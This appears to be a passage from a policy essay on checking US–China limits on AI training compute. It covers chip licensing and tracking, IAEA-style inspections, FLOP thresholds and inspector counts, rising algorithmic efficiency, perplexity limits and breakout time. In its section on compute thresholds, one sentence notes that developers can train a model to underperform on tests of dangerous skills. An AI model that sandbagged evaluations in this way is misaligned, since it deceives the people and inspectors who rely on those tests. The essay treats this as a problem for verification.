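The RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) examines two such designs. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, which the owner must keep renewing. Under the fixed-set design, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of chips, so that owners can't combine small purchases into a large cluster.

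Chip licences that each allowed a certain number of operations could enforce a compute limit directly. An owner would use up the allowance before finishing a forbidden run, so nobody would have to detect the violation afterwards. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down permitted work. If the United States and China both had to sign each licence, either could close the other's data centres by refusing. Few governments would accept that for computers that run their banks, hospitals or armed forces.

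China has already objected to much milder proposals. In July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that they cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulators also pointed to the call in Congress for compulsory tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, responds to such fears by saying that the bill does not require a kill switch and that companies, not the government, would hold the location data. A Chinese regulator would still have to trust an American company's account of what its firmware did.

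The American system is also one-sided. It covers chips that leave the United States, whereas a treaty would also have to cover the much larger number that stay there and the chips that Chinese companies design. American companies would run the tool, and American officials would audit the results. Chinese buyers have a strong incentive to defeat it because its purpose is to keep chips out of China. A version that both sides could use would need jointly controlled timing servers and the open designs that Shavit recommended. It would have to locate Nvidia's chips in Virginia as reliably as Huawei's in Guizhou. Both versions would rely on the same physics of timed signals, so American experience with them could still be useful.

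### What the nuclear inspectorate does

Proposals for an AI inspectorate usually take the IAEA as their model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has and where. The agency then checks the books for each site over a set period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

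Plants that handle powders and liquids rarely get exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency therefore asks whether the gap could conceal a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors visit to measure samples and use seals and cameras to confirm that nothing moves between visits. For separated plutonium, they aim to detect a diversion within a month.

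This kind of accounting would be easier for chips. Chips have serial numbers and, unlike nuclear material, leave no residue in pipes, so the books should balance exactly. The equivalent of a significant quantity would be the number of chips that could finish a forbidden run in the time available. For 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, that is about 12,900 H100s at full rated speed.

The analogy with nuclear material fails for a more basic reason. To misuse plutonium in a sealed store, a state must move it, but it can break a compute limit with chips that never leave their racks. An agency could therefore account for every chip in a country and still miss the violation. It would also need transcripts, network taps or other evidence of what the chips had been doing.

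Hidden sites are a problem for both nuclear and computing inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the activities it declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples. Traces of uranium can remain in a building for years. Computing leaves no such residue, so inspectors looking for a secret data centre would depend on evidence from its power supply and cooling, satellite images and informants.

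The IAEA cannot punish a state that breaks its obligations, but its board reports any violation it finds to the United Nations Security Council. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites, and the board referred the case. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The United States and China can both veto Council action, so referral would be of little use against either. The remaining penalty would be the one in the temptation game, a return to racing.

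The five recognised nuclear powers also choose which of their civilian sites to open to the IAEA, and they exclude their weapons programmes from its inspections. The agency was therefore never designed to restrain the strongest states, but an AI agency would have to restrain those states first.

### Proposals for an AI agency

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made the best-known proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. They suggested that companies first adopt such measures voluntarily and that individual countries follow. The proposal is a short statement of principle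 and does not explain why a government would let the inspectors in.

In a 2025 paper on four institutions for frontier AI, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposes using access to chips as an incentive for states to accept oversight. National regulators would supervise large training runs, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their work. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. States accept nuclear safeguards partly for a similar reason, to obtain civilian nuclear technology.

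| Body | Could it inspect? | What would trigger an inspection? | Who would have to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes, mainly at declared sites | A regular schedule, or doubts about a declaration | Treaty members without nuclear weapons; the nuclear powers choose which sites to offer |
| OpenAI's proposed authority | Yes | A project that passes a threshold of capability or resources | Every state able to host such a project |
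| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | It would monitor national regulators | Certification, on which chip imports depend | States that supply chips, then those that import them |

Belfield's incentive works best on countries that can't make advanced chips. It is weaker for China, which is building its own chip industry, and it gives the agency little leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The agreement could prevent a third country from becoming a haven for forbidden runs, but China and the United States would need another reason to accept it.

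In September 2026, some twenty governments called for an international body to oversee AI. Its inspectors would still need a treaty, or at least the consent of each host state, to enter data centres. If the United States and China did not take part, the agency would have no access to most of the world's AI computing power.

### Would the great powers let inspectors in?

Powerful states may resist AI inspections to protect their sovereignty, but the United States, China and Russia all accept routine inspections of their declared chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. However, no member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years, and the American law that implements the Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. Routine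 visits to declared data centres therefore seem more attainable than a right to search anywhere.

Military data centres would be even harder to inspect. If an agreement exempted them, each side could do forbidden training on its bases. The United States and Russia did inspect each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty, up to 18 times a year each, until the pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. A data centre has no equally simple item to count, because the work that inspectors would need to check is itself the secret. The nearest equivalent is Scher and Thiergart's idea of limiting the connections between groups of chips, which inspectors could check without seeing any code. Governments could also cap the number of chips at exempt sites, although the cap would have to be well below 12,900 H100s to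 rule out a 10^26 FLOP run within 90 days.

Chips already in circulation present a different problem, as the smuggling estimates show. An agreement could give owners time to register them without penalty, then treat any unregistered chip as a violation, whatever it was computing. Inspectors would then only need to find the chip. But a government that had decided to hide a reserve of chips would not register them, and neither side could be sure how large the other's reserve was.

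None of this can start without the consent of the United States and China. Supporters of a gradual approach reply that the IAEA also acquired its powers in stages, and that companies or allied states could test the methods first. Such tests would improve the methods and might make it easier for the two governments to consent, but they would not restrain a rival that did not take part.

### What the United States and China have agreed

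In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the clearest commitment on AI between their two governments. The statement didn't limit computing power or provide for inspections. Compliance would be very hard to check, because the evidence lies in each country's most secret command systems, and software that advises an officer may look much like software that makes the decision.

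In 2026 Daley analysed a still hypothetical agreement to declare large training runs and let the other side monitor them. Meanwhile, American chip policy was becoming more restrictive. Faisal reports that one of the bills attached to the defence package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In November the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting chips in other countries. The United States can adopt and enforce such measures without China's consent, but a mutual limit would need Chinese officials to help find the same chips that American officials are trying to keep from China.

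## How does the need for checking affect which limit is chosen?

If the United States and China opened their data centres to each other, they would still have to decide what to limit. Most proposals limit training compute, largely because it is easier to check than the AI abilities that governments worry about, such as helping someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid.

Developers estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, because they have to reserve the chips. But nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained. By then it may be too late, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which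 wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a model uses more easily than they can check its abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, which an auditor could convert into operations. Tests of ability have no agreed standard, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the score, so two rival inspectorates could test the same model and honestly disagree. Developers can also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. The article still treats compute only as a filter for selecting models for closer testing, because some dangerous models, such as those that design molecules, need very little of it.

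A compute limit between rival governments must stand out enough that each expects the other to stop there. Inspectors must be able to verify compliance, and the limit must keep tracking danger as AI changes. Adjusting the limit to meet one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet.

### Why this power of ten?

*The Strategy of Conflict* explained why a limit should be conspicuous, but a limit set in FLOP may not be. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, argues that "Shut it all down" is a focal point because it has no details to settle, so people who hear a garbled version can still work out what everyone else means. A ban on training above a certain number of FLOP requires choosing the number, and every company or government will lobby for one that suits it. The essay concludes that such a policy can't be a focal point until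 people treat its number as special.

Governments have begun to turn some numbers into focal points. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, uses 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. Powers of ten also discourage small concessions, since a negotiator who asked for 1.3 × 10^25 would have to justify choosing that number over 1.4 × 10^25.

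But wanting a round number doesn't determine which power of ten to choose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists suggested thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The existing laws are also imperfect precedents for a ban, because crossing their thresholds only triggers duties such as reporting and safety testing.

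Governments could agree on a limit of 10^25 operations and still mean different things by it. The European figure includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, whereas most published estimates of training compute cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. A treaty would have to specify which computation counts toward the limit.

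A limit can work even if the exact number seems arbitrary. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although no physical threshold separates 150 kilotons from 140. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the treaty as a precedent for its own compute limits. But the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure each other's explosions.

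A limit of zero avoids the problem of choosing a number, and it can also be easier to check. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under an earlier plan, each would have kept 100 warheads on such missiles outside Europe, so an inspector who found a missile would have had to work out whether it was permitted. Under the complete ban, any such missile found after the destruction deadline was a violation. The ban didn't make the treaty permanent, however. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

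A ban on all AI training would have the same advantage at known data centres, where inspectors would only need to detect training, not measure it. But the chips that train models also run existing ones, whereas the missiles had no civilian use. People can train small models on a laptop, so any enforceable ban needs a numerical minimum size. MIRI's position is close to "Shut it all down", yet its draft agreement contains three FLOP thresholds and a limit on the size of chip clusters.

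### What a lower limit costs to check

Cutting the limit tenfold requires about ten times as many inspections, because a smaller forbidden run leaves evidence on fewer chips. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors worldwide for a limit of 10^25 FLOP can therefore be scaled to other limits if nothing else changes. The last column of the table adjusts the estimate for the projected stock of chips at the end of 2026 and the use of 8-bit arithmetic, and covers every run above the limit, not just those above twice the limit.

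| Limit in FLOP | Who uses it | Inspectors, Shavit's assumptions | Inspectors, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California | 23 | 160 |
| 10^25 | European Union | 230 | 1,600 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft, as a ban | 2,300 | 16,000 |
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft, for monitoring | 230,000 | 1.6 million |

Even under Shavit's assumptions, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors to examine almost a quarter of the world's chips every year, and a limit of 10^22 FLOP would require them to examine each chip about 23 times a year. Random sampling is not a practical way to enforce a limit that low.

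The MIRI draft relies on concentrating the chips instead. States would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, as would further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country could refuse. The developer would also have to show the agreement's technical staff all its training code and data. This disclosure would make checking easier but expose the secrets that Shavit's design is meant to protect.

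MIRI's researchers acknowledged that a higher limit would be easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 FLOP run. They gave this little weight and, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, preferred a limit well below the compute used for the largest existing models. In 2025, their threshold of 10^24 FLOP was already below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

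They also concede that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, but they point out that such a cluster would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. This assumes the chips run at full rated speed. At half speed it would take four years. But a state could hide several clusters. Eight, bought for about $4 million in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months at full speed if they could train together without losing efficiency. The draft forbids owners from linking small clusters in this way, but inspectors could enforce the ban only if they knew the clusters existed.

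### How a fixed limit goes out of date

A limit that inspectors can check may still stop tracking danger, because of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it rises about sixfold a year. If so, a limit meant to hold capability at the same level would have to fall sixfold a year:

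limit after t years = starting limit / 6^t

After two years, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would be 36 times lower, at about 2.8 × 10^23, and Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors would rise to about 8,350. If the world's computing capacity also kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the number of inspections would rise about 240-fold.

The rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which would require a ninefold cut over two years. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that implies a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, or a sixfold cut over two years. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, can be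 equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute, according to the law journal article.

Efficiency gains also weaken MIRI's reassurance about small clusters. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 2.8 × 10^22 in two years, and 16 H100s could train it in 20 days.

The higher of the two legal thresholds, 10^26 FLOP, already misses important models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 used less than this, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.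 Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

Some readers thought this seriously damaged plans for an international agreement. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argued that small unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models, if they couldn't already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute more dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26. Both points are reasonable. The disclosure shows that a cap of 10^26 would have allowed most of a leading company's 2026 models, but it does not show that anyone could build the most dangerous ones with a few hidden chips.

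### Restricting research or lowering the limit

MIRI proposes to address rising efficiency by restricting the research that causes it. Under the draft agreement, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so a new algorithm in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. States would also rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

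Forbidden research is much harder to find than a large cluster, because an idea for a better algorithm needs no building or power supply. MIRI's researchers also warned that restrictions on research would be harder to verify if AI systems able to do it became widespread. McCandlish says that AI is already doing more of this work, which makes counting skilled people less reassuring than it was in 2025.

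Governments could instead keep lowering the limit. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limit, while other researchers suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto on that council, so either could block a permanent reduction.

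Frequent revision would also make the limit less conspicuous. After one sixfold cut, 10^25 becomes about 1.7 × 10^24, which nobody would choose without a calculation. The parties could keep round numbers by agreeing in advance to cut the limit tenfold about every 15 months, or roughly sixfold a year. But this would commit them to a forecast of algorithmic progress, and a state that thought the forecast too pessimistic would have reason to leave. Some researchers would instead define the limit in "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for efficiency much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

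### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist recommended comparing models by perplexity, a measure closer to capability (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

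Perplexity reflects progress from better algorithms as well as from more compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times as fast. A FLOP limit would reflect only the part of that acceleration, if any, that came from larger training runs.

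The measure has its own weaknesses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable. Models predict text in small units called tokens, and Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could manipulate the score. They think such limits would be useful within a wider set of rules, but not as good as other proposals.

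Rival states would also have difficulty confirming the scores of each other's models. An inspector would have to run the other side's model on an agreed text, or trust a machine that did so. A secret model would have no score to confirm, so inspectors would still need to track chips to find it.

Another proposal would limit the computing power used for research, which could slow algorithmic progress without banning particular ideas. In Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), companies would disclose how they divide their compute among customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the share for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. But auditors would have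 to judge the purpose of each job, which leaves more room for dispute than counting operations, because an experiment on safety can look much like one on capabilities.

### Setting the limit by the time left to respond

Another approach is to choose a limit that leaves the other side enough time to respond. Breakout time is how long a party would need to get from what an agreement permits to what it is meant to prevent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. A one-year minimum is easy to remember and addresses Daley's concern that detection may come too late.

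For AI, breakout time depends more on how many chips a state has than on the limit for a single run. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train. A state with 100,000 H100s could train it in about 12 days at full rated speed, whether the legal limit was 10^24 or 10^25. An agreement that guaranteed a year's warning could let the state use only about 3,200 H100s together. The United States and China would not accept so few chips for their whole economies, so the rest of their chips would need physical restrictions, such as the limits on connections between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Breakout time would then include the time needed to rewire a data centre.

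Scher and colleagues suggest that if states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal would still let states keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and it relies on verification and enforcement to stop a breakout.

The calculation for Iran used the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium, and physicists knew how much material a bomb required. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI model would require. If the true requirement were 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the 12 days would become about 28 hours. Two governments could agree on a year's warning and still disagree widely about how many chips that allowed.

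### Declaring large runs instead of banning them

Daley avoids some of these difficulties with a less demanding hypothetical agreement, which would require large training runs to be declared and monitored but would not cap their size. He considers warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but thinks it could still reduce the risk of surprise. He accepts training compute as the indicator for now but not permanently, since models can also gain abilities by using more compute when they answer questions.

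Choosing the wrong number would do less harm in an agreement that sets a declaration threshold than in one that sets a cap. A cap that is too low stops useful work, and one that is too high permits what it was meant to prevent. A declaration threshold that is too low mainly creates extra monitoring, so the parties could set it well below the level they feared, although they would need more inspections as they lowered it.

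Declaration might also reduce the temptation to cheat. In the temptation game, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from undetected cheating, R the payoff from compliance and P the payoff from an open race. A state that can legally train any model gains only secrecy by hiding one, so T should be lower than under a cap. But R is also lower, because both sides continue to develop more powerful AI. If T fell from 5 to 3.2 and R from 4 to 3, with P still at 2, the required chance of detection would fall from 1/3 to 1/6. If T fell only to 3.5, the required chance would remain 1/3. Declaration is easier to enforce only if secrecy is worth little, which is unlikely if a surprise lead could be decisive.

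The existing legal thresholds suit this kind of agreement better than they suit a ban, because they already trigger duties to report and test. If the United States and China had adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations, companies could have trained most of the 2026 Claude models without declaring them. The European threshold of 10^25 would cover more models but require about ten times as much inspection.
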